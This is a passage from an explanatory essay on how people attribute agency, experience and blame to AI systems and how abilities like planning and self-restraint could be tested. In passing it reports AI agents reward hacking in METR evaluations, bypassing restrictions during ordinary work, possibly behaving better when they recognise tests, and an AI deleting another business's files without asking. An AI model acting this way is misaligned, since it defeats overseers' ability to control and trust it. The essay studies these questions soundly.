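Agency mattered somewhat less for AIs than for the other entities, and experience added something only for AIs. How much it added is uncertain, because agency and experience have nearly equal weights in one analysis, but agency has more than three times the weight of experience in the other. These results therefore don't establish that experience matters as much as agency when people judge AIs.

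Experience may count at all because someone who grants a chatbot a little feeling has begun to see it as a kind of person, with duties as well as feelings. As in Joo's first study, though, holding an AI responsible could instead lead people to perceive more mind in it. The survey cannot show which explanation is right because, unlike Pauketat and colleagues' study of Corion, it did not vary how much mind the AIs seemed to have.

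The agency and experience ratings also leave most of the differences between AIs unexplained. A hypothetical AI with Cicero's agency rating and Jennie's experience rating, the highest averages for any AI, would have a predicted moral agency of 47, and one with the lowest averages on both would have 39. The actual averages run from 23 to 55, so something other than perceived mind must account for much of the difference between the Roomba and the Tesla.

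### Why the best planner was not the most responsible

Cicero, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score but ranked above only the Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program, on moral agency. Participants had read that Cicero can "use deceptive strategies", but they may have seen little reason to hold it responsible for this, since deceiving opponents is part of Diplomacy and the only harm to them is losing a game.

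Ladak and colleagues suggest that people think about the harm a system could do in its job. A car can kill a pedestrian, and a mental health chatbot can leave a desperate person worse off. This explanation fits the Tesla, Wysa and Replika well, but it does not easily explain the score of Sophia, a robot that gives speeches, or why Sophia scored higher than Spot, a four-legged industrial robot that looks able to hurt someone. Sophia's human form may have made a difference.

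The mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues also suggests that verdicts depend on the particular case. In one case, an AI deleted another business's files without asking, and 37% of verdicts gave the AI some of the fault. In another, an AI's diet plan was safe and came with a warning, but a friend's advice to fast put a man in hospital. Only 9.5% of those verdicts gave the AI any fault. Because the researchers assigned the cases at random, the gap is much more likely to reflect what the AI did than general opinions about AI.

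The way Ladak and colleagues calculated moral agency may also have raised the Tesla's score. Half of the score comes from ratings of wrongness, which Kneer and Stuart's study of farm robots showed can follow a different pattern from ratings of blame. Suppose a participant rates a car running someone over as 100 for wrongness, but gives the car only 10 for responsibility because she blames the company. Her average is 55, the same as the Tesla's. Answers to the two questions generally rose and fell together across the 26 entities, so this cannot be the usual pattern, but it could be more common for cars than for cats. By contrast, some participants may have struggled to imagine Cicero harming a person at all.

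Two of Ladak and colleagues' other explanations concern the observer. When it is unclear who is responsible for an accident, people may hold responsible whatever was closest to the harm, often the car. Or people may dislike machines making moral decisions and so judge them more strictly. A survey could test the explanation based on harm by describing the same system in a harmless job and a dangerous one, and asking separately about wrongness and responsibility.

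### Machine, tool or companion

The way an AI is presented to people can also affect how they rate it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults with little technical knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

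Participants then rated language models on 40 abilities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Factor analysis produced three groups of abilities, which Chen and colleagues called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Abilities | Companion video | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, but physiological ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change ratings in any group. People can apparently come to see more thought and emotion in a chatbot without thinking it has bodily needs.

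The name "emotional" is a little misleading, because this group also included intentions, beliefs and free will. The cognitive group included reasoning, remembering and doing computations. In the Path Model, intentions matter a great deal for blame, so presenting a chatbot as a friend might affect how people judge it when it does harm, though Chen and colleagues did not ask about blame. They also dropped pain and guilt from the list they adapted from Weisman and colleagues, so their results don't show whether the video would make people think a chatbot can feel guilty.

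Random assignment shows that the companion video raised the ratings, but the meaning of the higher ratings is less clear. Viewers may simply have repeated what they had just heard, although Chen and colleagues still found the effect after removing the five abilities the video had mentioned, which makes this less likely. Viewers could still have guessed from the video what sort of answer was expected.

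In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and ten of the abilities. The companion video again raised the ratings. This time participants also answered factual questions with help from an invented language model, Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had watched, so seeing more mind in language models did not make people noticeably more likely to follow one, at least on factual questions.

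### How ratings have changed

Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly useful as a baseline. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, Sentience Institute found that 18% of American adults thought sentient AI already existed. In 2023, 20% did. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, notes that perceptions of mind in AI and moral concern for it rose significantly between those two years. But Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the share who thought sentient AI already existed at 17% in late 2024. That figure is based on 1,099 respondents and has a margin of error of about two points, so there is little sign that the belief spread between 2021 and 2024, even though AI improved greatly.

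In the same report, answers differed depending on where participants were recruited. Among 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, only 11% thought sentient AI existed. They also saw less mind in AI overall, although they had more experience with it. Ladak, Chen and Nguyen all recruited through Prolific, so their studies may understate how much mind Americans in general see in these systems.

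Chen and colleagues asked the same questions in two studies, which allows one of the few such comparisons over time. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings of cognitive abilities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of emotional abilities hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). They suggest that the fall may reflect growing familiarity with the technology. Disappointment could be part of this, because among participants who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not. But Theta was an unusually poor assistant, with three-quarters of its answers wrong, self-contradictory or both. Some of the fall could also be due to a change in recruitment, since participants were screened by their knowledge of AI in the first study and by how often they used it in the second.

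The newest surveys, from 2026, do not show a clear rise either. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, which used Ladak's questions about agency and experience, two-thirds of participants rated the AI systems they used at zero for both pain and pleasure. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, 46 people recruited at places such as fairs and a museum rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After chatting with a Replika companion for 15 minutes, they rated it at 3.92 and 2.29. That sample is too small to tell us much about the public, but larger surveys also found higher ratings for agency than for experience.

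Nguyen's survey also suggests that someone who rates the AI they use high on planning may well rate it much lower on self-control. Nguyen and colleagues report a reliability of 0.60 for agency, a score made from these two questions. The reliability of such a score depends on how strongly the answers correlate, and 0.60 implies a correlation of about 0.43. Ladak and colleagues report 0.83, which implies about 0.71, but their entities ranged from a rock to an adult human, and such a wide range raises correlations.

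*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites several recent studies as signs that the public is increasingly ready to see current technology as conscious. This trend may apply to consciousness in the everyday sense but not to the capacity to feel pain and pleasure.

There is less evidence about AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 97% of the participants who had used an AI they considered socially intelligent named a chatbot, and 3% named a robot. When explaining what made an AI socially intelligent, people mostly mentioned observable behaviour, such as responding to emotion or being pleasant, rather than intentions. When people give opinions about "agents", they may therefore still be judging largely how an AI converses.

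### Opinions and abilities

A high rating may not express a firm belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people who call a chatbot conscious may believe it is, or may only be endorsing the words. Asking what they would do if the chatbot asked them not to delete it might help distinguish the two.

People who sincerely believe that an AI system has a mind may be wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a humanlike mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* describes a survey of 300 Americans in which people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Frequent users may know the system better, but they have also read more of its fluent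 text, and people who already see a mind in it may enjoy using it more.

People can also underestimate an AI system's mental abilities. Ladak's participants gave AlphaZero less agency than an ant, even though it plans its moves in a board game by searching through possible continuations. The question about self-control may explain part of this low rating, because AlphaZero has no obvious impulses to control. But if participants thought that AlphaZero could not plan, they were mistaken, and that mistake could not be detected from their ratings alone.

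## Choosing and testing the relevant abilities for machines

To find mistakes like the one about AlphaZero, people have to test the machine, and they must first decide which abilities are worth testing. There are at least five ways to decide, and they treat planning, self-control and thirst quite differently.

### Starting from a theory of blame

A researcher can take a theory of blame and list the abilities it requires. The Path Model, for instance, requires a grasp of norms, control over one's behaviour and, for accidents, the ability to foresee and prevent the harm. It does not require the ability to feel thirst. In the case of the delivery robot that knocked down the old man, the researcher would ask whether it could tell that it was about to hit him, whether it knew that it should give way to pedestrians, and whether it could have stopped.

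*Toward RAPS* (2024) takes the same route from a definition of autonomy. It offers 15 questionnaire items based on five components that Beer and colleagues had identified: sensing, planning, acting, acting with an intent towards a goal, and doing so without external control. This is close to autonomy in the engineering sense. A robot could get full marks without ever holding anything back, so a researcher who borrowed these items to study blame would cover planning and miss self-control. (The five dimensions of agency that Dung proposes have the same gap.)

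A list of abilities based on a theory will include any mistakes in that theory. Someone who started from Véliz's argument would put the capacity for pleasure and pain at the top, and writing good questions about that capacity would not show whether she is right. But every item comes with a reason, so critics know what to argue against.

### Choosing by loadings

A second way is to pick the items that best represent each group found by factor analysis. Malle did this to build a short questionnaire about minds. He collected 62 items that had appeared at least twice across the 2007 survey, the surveys by Weisman and colleagues, and his own data. For each item he calculated an index from its average loadings:

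index = loading on its own group − average loading on the other two groups

He aimed for an index of at least 0.30 and wanted each item to have loaded above 0.50 on the same group at least twice. He then dropped items whose content another item already covered and items that loaded substantially on two groups.

Here is the calculation for planning and thirst, with invented loadings:

| Item | Moral and Mental Regulation | Affect | Reality Interaction |
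|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Thirst | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

planning: 0.70 − (0.10 + 0.34) ÷ 2 = 0.48

thirst: 0.86 − (0.04 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.80

Both items pass, and thirst passes more easily. The index measures how cleanly an item belongs to one group, which need not be related to blame. The 0.30 rule would have kept hunger and dropped planning if applied only to the real loadings from the 2007 survey. Planning loaded 0.82 on agency and 0.55 on experience, a difference of only 0.27, while the difference for hunger was 0.82.

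Malle's other rules make up for weaknesses in the index. An item with loadings of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.10 scores 0.35 on the index even though it belongs only weakly to any group, and an item with loadings of 0.85, 0.60 and 0 scores 0.55 even though it clearly belongs to two.

These rules left 42 items, which Malle used in his fourth study. He then removed 12 more. Ten had weak or divided loadings, and two changed groups depending on whether he asked what agents can do or what people want robots to do. From the rest he kept 20 items, the four with the highest loadings in each of five groups. The groups are negative feelings, positive social feelings, moral cognition, social cognition and reality interaction. A researcher who needs only three scores can merge the two groups of feelings into one and the moral and social cognition groups into another.

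The merged social-moral score is less useful for studying blame. Its items include both upholding moral values and setting goals (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022, *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*). If people blame a machine more when this score is high, researchers can't tell from the score whether people were responding to the machine's goals or its values.

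Malle also dropped hunger from one of his studies of what people want in a home robot, reasoning that it plainly does not apply to robots. That is sensible for such a study, but dropping hunger from a study of whether bodily needs affect blame would assume the answer to the question being tested.

### Asking people which abilities matter

A third way to choose the abilities is to ask people what autonomy and sentience mean. Before their experiments on Corion, Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults. In the first, 124 people defined the two terms in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.

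In the second pilot, 100 people ranked abilities by how closely they related to autonomy and sentience. They ranked self-control, free will, choosing for oneself, not depending on others and being able to revise one's goals as central to autonomy. They associated sentience with a more mixed set: emotions, pain and pleasure, and moods, but also self-awareness, human-like intelligence and being alive. The third pilot tested the resulting descriptions of Corion with 150 people.

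Free will came up under both headings, so some readers may assume that a machine described as having free will also has feelings. That makes it a poor choice for an experiment meant to separate the two kinds of ability. Self-control does not have this problem, at least judging by the abilities that Pauketat and colleagues mention.

The pilots examined which abilities belong to autonomy and sentience, but an ability can be central to either without affecting blame. A pilot on blame might ask people which abilities a delivery robot would need before they could fairly blame it for hitting someone. But people may not know what influences their judgments. Someone might rank feelings last and still judge a robot more harshly if it enjoys its work. A ranking also shows only the order of the abilities, so the second could matter almost as much as the first or hardly at all.

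### Testing which ratings predict blame

Researchers can also test directly which abilities are linked to blame. Participants read about a machine that has caused harm, rate its abilities, and say how much they blame it. Researchers then use regression to find which ratings help predict blame. They select abilities for this link, which neither loadings nor rankings can establish.

Abilities that people usually see together are hard to separate this way. If ratings of two abilities have a correlation of r, measuring the separate weight of each takes more participants, by a factor of

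1 ÷ (1 − r²)

For planning and self-control, the survey by Nguyen and colleagues implied a correlation of about 0.43, which requires 1.2 times as many people. The wider range of beings that Ladak and colleagues used implied a correlation of 0.71, which requires twice as many. Blaming an agent can also change how people rate it, and a larger sample does not solve this problem. Asking about the machine's abilities before mentioning the harm would help.

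Asking about thirst raises a separate problem because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the video study by Chen and colleagues, participants who had not seen the companion video rated language models' physiological abilities at 1.12 out of 7 on average. If the answers were whole numbers, at most 12% were above the minimum of 1, since each of those adds at least a full point to the total.

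An item that everyone rates at zero has no variance, or spread, and so cannot account for any difference in blame. An item that almost everyone rates at zero is nearly as useless. Suppose that thinking a machine can feel thirst makes a person blame it more by one standard deviation, which would be a large effect. How much of the variation in blame this explains depends on how many people think so:

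| People who think the machine feels thirst | Variation in blame explained | Sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | about 30 |
| 10% | 8% | about 90 |
| 1% | 1% | about 800 |
| None | 0% | no sample is large enough |

In the first three rows, the belief has the same effect on anyone who holds it. A researcher who keeps only the items that predict blame would keep thirst in the first row and probably drop it in the third. Dropping it is reasonable for a short questionnaire about existing machines, but it does not show that thirst has no bearing on blame, just as a study of a town without smokers could not show that smoking is harmless.

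No pattern in the ratings could show that thirst is *morally* irrelevant either, because regression describes how people judge, not how they ought to. A better reason to leave thirst out is that a prison guard with adipsia, who cannot feel thirst, would still have no excuse for leaving a prisoner without water.

Opinions about machines may also change. The HRI Scale Database's *Anthropomorphism Rasch* (2024) describes a scale by Ruijten and colleagues that orders human-like traits by how likely people are to attribute them to robots. On such a scale, a trait that people attribute to almost no robot still distinguishes among the few robots that seem nearly human. Thirst could therefore become predictive if engineers built machines that many people believed to be thirsty.

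### Varying the abilities independently

Experimenters can study such machines before they exist, because they can describe a robot with any ability in a story. The fifth way is to vary several abilities independently and see which ones change people's judgments. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis did this with 11 features at once, using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between profiles made of randomly combined features.

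Each of 1,163 American participants saw 13 pairs of artificial beings, for a total of 30,238 profiles. The profiles showed seven of the 11 features, with a random level for each. For example, a being might express emotions "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". Participants said which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. Because the levels were random, beings that expressed emotions were no more likely than others to have a human-like body, so the analysis could separate the effects of these two features.

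The effect of a feature is the difference between how often people chose beings with its highest level and how often they chose those with its lowest:

| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acting on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expressing emotions | 22 |
| Recognising emotions | 18 |
| Cooperating with humans | 18 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 16 |
| Trying to avoid damage | 12 |
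| Acting without human control | 11 |
| Using human language | 11 |
| Running a complex program | 9 |
| Intelligence, "to a great extent" compared with "somewhat" | 8 |

The remaining feature was the being's purpose. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one made for companionship.

These results concern the AI as a possible victim, so they don't show what would make people blame it. They do cast doubt on choosing abilities by whether they belong to agency or experience. The 2007 survey grouped morality with agency, which had a much weaker link with concern about harm than experience did. Yet in this study, acting on moral judgments did as much as expressing emotions to make harming an AI seem wrong. The list of features is also not ideal for studying blame, since it combines memory, learning and planning under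 intelligence and leaves out self-restraint and bodily needs.

A version for blame could show two delivery robots that have each knocked down a man and broken his wrist. Their descriptions would vary at random in six ways:

- whether the robot can work out where people will be in a few seconds' time
- whether it can abandon a delivery once it has started
- whether it knows that hurting people is wrong
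- whether it would feel guilty afterwards
- whether it feels thirst when its cooling water runs low
- whether a human supervisor could have stepped in

Every description should cover all six, because people tend to fill in what a story leaves out, as they did with Corion. Participants would say which robot deserves more blame and rate each one on a scale that starts at "none". Without the ratings, a participant who thought neither robot deserved any blame would still have to choose one as more to blame.

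In an invented example, participants choose 66% of the robots that can abandon a delivery and 34% of those that can't, but 51% of the thirsty robots and 49% of the others. Restraint then has an effect of 32 percentage points, and thirst has an effect of 2. The experiment on harm estimated its effects to within about two points either way, so an experiment of that size could barely distinguish the effect of thirst from zero, but it could show with some confidence that thirst matters much less than restraint.

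Some combinations would be hard to picture, such as a robot that feels guilty but has no idea that hurting people is wrong. Ladak and colleagues had a similar problem in the conjoint study, so they left out a "not at all" level for intelligence because many of the other features require some intelligence. People choosing between lists of features may also weigh them differently from people who have just watched a robot hit someone.

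### Two ready-made scales

Researchers can use an existing scale instead of building their own list, but the names can be misleading. For example, the Perceived Moral Agency scale by Banks and the Perceived Agency scale by Trafton and colleagues sound interchangeable.

Banks's scale has ten items in two parts, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024). One part covers morality, and the other covers dependency, meaning reliance on programming or other human control. A high dependency score counts as an absence of agency. Dependency may determine whether people blame the machine or its makers. But a high dependency score doesn't imply a low opinion of a robot's planning, because a person can think that the robot depends entirely on its program and that the program enables it to plan well.

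*The AI Double Standard* (2024) compared Banks's scale with separate ratings of moral and immoral action. For a chatbot assistant, scores on the scale correlated at 0.65 with ratings for moral actions and −0.56 with ratings for immoral ones. The figures for a human assistant were almost the same (0.64 and −0.58), which suggests that the scale works similarly for people and machines. However, the opposite signs suggest that people gave higher scores to agents they thought were good, which is worrying because a swindler who knows exactly what he is doing is as much a moral agent as an honest person.

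The scale by Trafton and colleagues measures something else. They define perceived agency as the impression that an entity's own thoughts and feelings drive its actions more than its surroundings do. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) lists the 13 items. Several concern goals, such as whether the entity acts with purpose and can create new goals. Others ask whether it can adapt to different situations, show emotions to people, or do well at hosting a dinner party, including the menu and the cooking. (A further item, whether it has a face, only checks that people are paying attention.)

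The dinner party is a good test of perceived planning, but none of the items covers self-restraint or the ability to tell right from wrong. Showing emotions also counts towards the score, so "agency" here includes some of what mind perception researchers call experience. For a study of blame, Banks's morality items and Trafton's goal items would complement each other, but self-restraint would still need a separate item.

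With either scale, a researcher who measures agency only after a robot has done wrong can't tell how much of the score comes from the wrongdoing. Frazier and colleagues showed 122 people a short video of a robot that either behaved politely, for example by joining the end of a queue, or broke a social rule, for example by pushing in. Using an older set of questions from the same line of research, people rated the polite robot 6.14 out of 7 for acting intentionally and the rude one 5.41. For awareness of what it was doing, the ratings were 5.83 and 4.88. People may have taken the rudeness for a malfunction. But in an earlier experiment that Frazier and colleagues describe, people attributed *more* mind to a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors.

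### Testing whether a machine can plan

None of these methods shows whether the people filling in the questionnaire are right about the machine. For planning, the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Human experts attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take serves as the measure of difficulty. AI agents then attempt each task six times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. The curve has roughly this form:

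chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

With a horizon of 12 hours and an invented slope of 1, the model would succeed at 67% of six-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour ones. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks were scarce, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 that lasted eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the rest.

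In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

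Progress was slower on work that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A week's work would be hard to finish without some planning. METR counts only tasks that people cannot easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. But a long horizon also reflects knowledge and skill. METR notes that agents often write code in one go where a person would need several attempts, which shortens the plan they need. Successive doublings of the horizon also do not represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results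 for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To isolate planning, a test needs two versions of the same job, one with independent steps and one in which an early choice affects what is possible later. In the second version, for example, a delivery robot that stops at the first charging point arrives at a building after it has closed. If a robot completes 90% of jobs of the first kind and 60% of the second, the 30-point gap is a reasonable measure of how much difficulty it has planning ahead. Blocking a road halfway through would test whether it can also revise a plan.

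### Testing self-restraint

Restraint is harder to test because it requires a temptation. An agent that never opens a locked file may be respecting the lock, but it may also have no use for the file or be unable to open it. A fair test gives the agent a goal, a shortcut to that goal, and a rule against taking the shortcut. The agent must be able to take the shortcut, and the tester should check that it understands the rule, for instance by asking it what the rule forbids.

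The test also needs a comparison in which the shortcut is allowed. Here are invented results for two agents:

| | Takes the shortcut when allowed | Takes it when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 80% | 4% |
| Second agent | 5% | 4% |

Both break the rule equally often, so a test without the comparison would give them the same score. But the rule cut the first agent's use of the shortcut by 95% and the second agent's by only 20%. The first agent shows restraint, whereas the second has little to restrain. (An agent might also do well by stopping whenever it meets any obstacle, so the test should include jobs where the right thing is to carry on.)

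In METR's time-horizon tests, an agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, partly with language models, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Without this check, an agent that cheated could look like a better planner than one that followed the rules and failed. The final time horizon doesn't show whether an agent never tried to cheat or tried often and lost credit for it, so a study of restraint should report the attempts separately.

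Developers have also seen agents get round a restriction during ordinary work, when they should have stopped to ask. Such incidents show that restraint can fail outside a test, but not how often, because nobody counts the times an agent meets a restriction and stops. Even if an agent breaks a rule in none of 100 test runs, its true violation rate could be as high as 3%, or 300 violations in 10,000 jobs. The rate could be even higher if the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them.

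### What a good result leaves open

An agent could pass both tests without being a moral agent. It might follow a rule against hurting pedestrians only because the rule was in its instructions, just as it follows a rule about file names. Giving it a bad rule would help testers check this. If it is just as willing to obey an instruction to drive at people who block the pavement, its restraint has little to do with understanding right and wrong.

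An agent that refused the bad rule would have done better, but philosophers would still disagree about it. Semler might accept the refusal as some evidence that the agent responds to moral reasons, if it could also explain the refusal and apply the same reason to new cases. Véliz would ask whether the agent can feel anything, which tests of planning and restraint do not measure, and Keshet would ask whether it had committed itself to anything.

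Failure doesn't show that a machine lacks the relevant ability either, and people blame agents based on what they *could* have done. A thief's poor restraint doesn't excuse him if he could have left the wallet alone. One collision doesn't show whether the delivery robot that hit the old man was unable to stop or was able to stop but failed to.

Engineers may be able to test a machine directly for the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require, by running the same program again from the same starting point. Nobody can return a person to the moment before she acted, but engineers could restore a robot's software and put a child, a crowd or a cardboard box in its path. A robot that stops for the child and the crowd was able to respond to some reasons.

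One such response is not enough, as the example of the man who would leave home only for a fire shows. The engineers should look for a sensible pattern across many cases, such as the robot stopping more readily for people than for boxes, and for a serious risk than for a slight one. A robot that showed this pattern would meet much of Fischer and Ravizza's condition. They also require the process to be the agent's own, and it is unclear how a robot could meet that requirement.

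### A recommended procedure

The five methods are most useful in combination, since each can correct some of the others' mistakes:

1. Choose one judgment, such as blame for a particular accident, and keep it separate from wrongness, cause and punishment.
2. List the abilities that rival theories of blame require, including at least one theory that requires feeling. Ask ordinary people what they would add.
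3. Use loadings to find items that duplicate each other, but don't drop an ability because it belongs to two groups, and don't average planning with self-control.
4. Vary the remaining abilities independently in stories about the accident, and keep those that change how much people blame the machine.
5. Test real machines for the same abilities, with a comparison condition for each test and many repeated runs.
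6. Argue separately about whether an agent with those abilities deserves blame.

On present evidence, the list should keep four abilities: foreseeing what an action will lead to, which includes planning; holding back or changing course; knowing which norms apply and why; and adjusting to reasons, including criticism. Guilt and concern for others should remain candidates until an experiment varies them separately from these four. The experiment should also include pain and thirst as examples of bodily sensation, but a questionnaire about the blame today's machines deserve can omit thirst.
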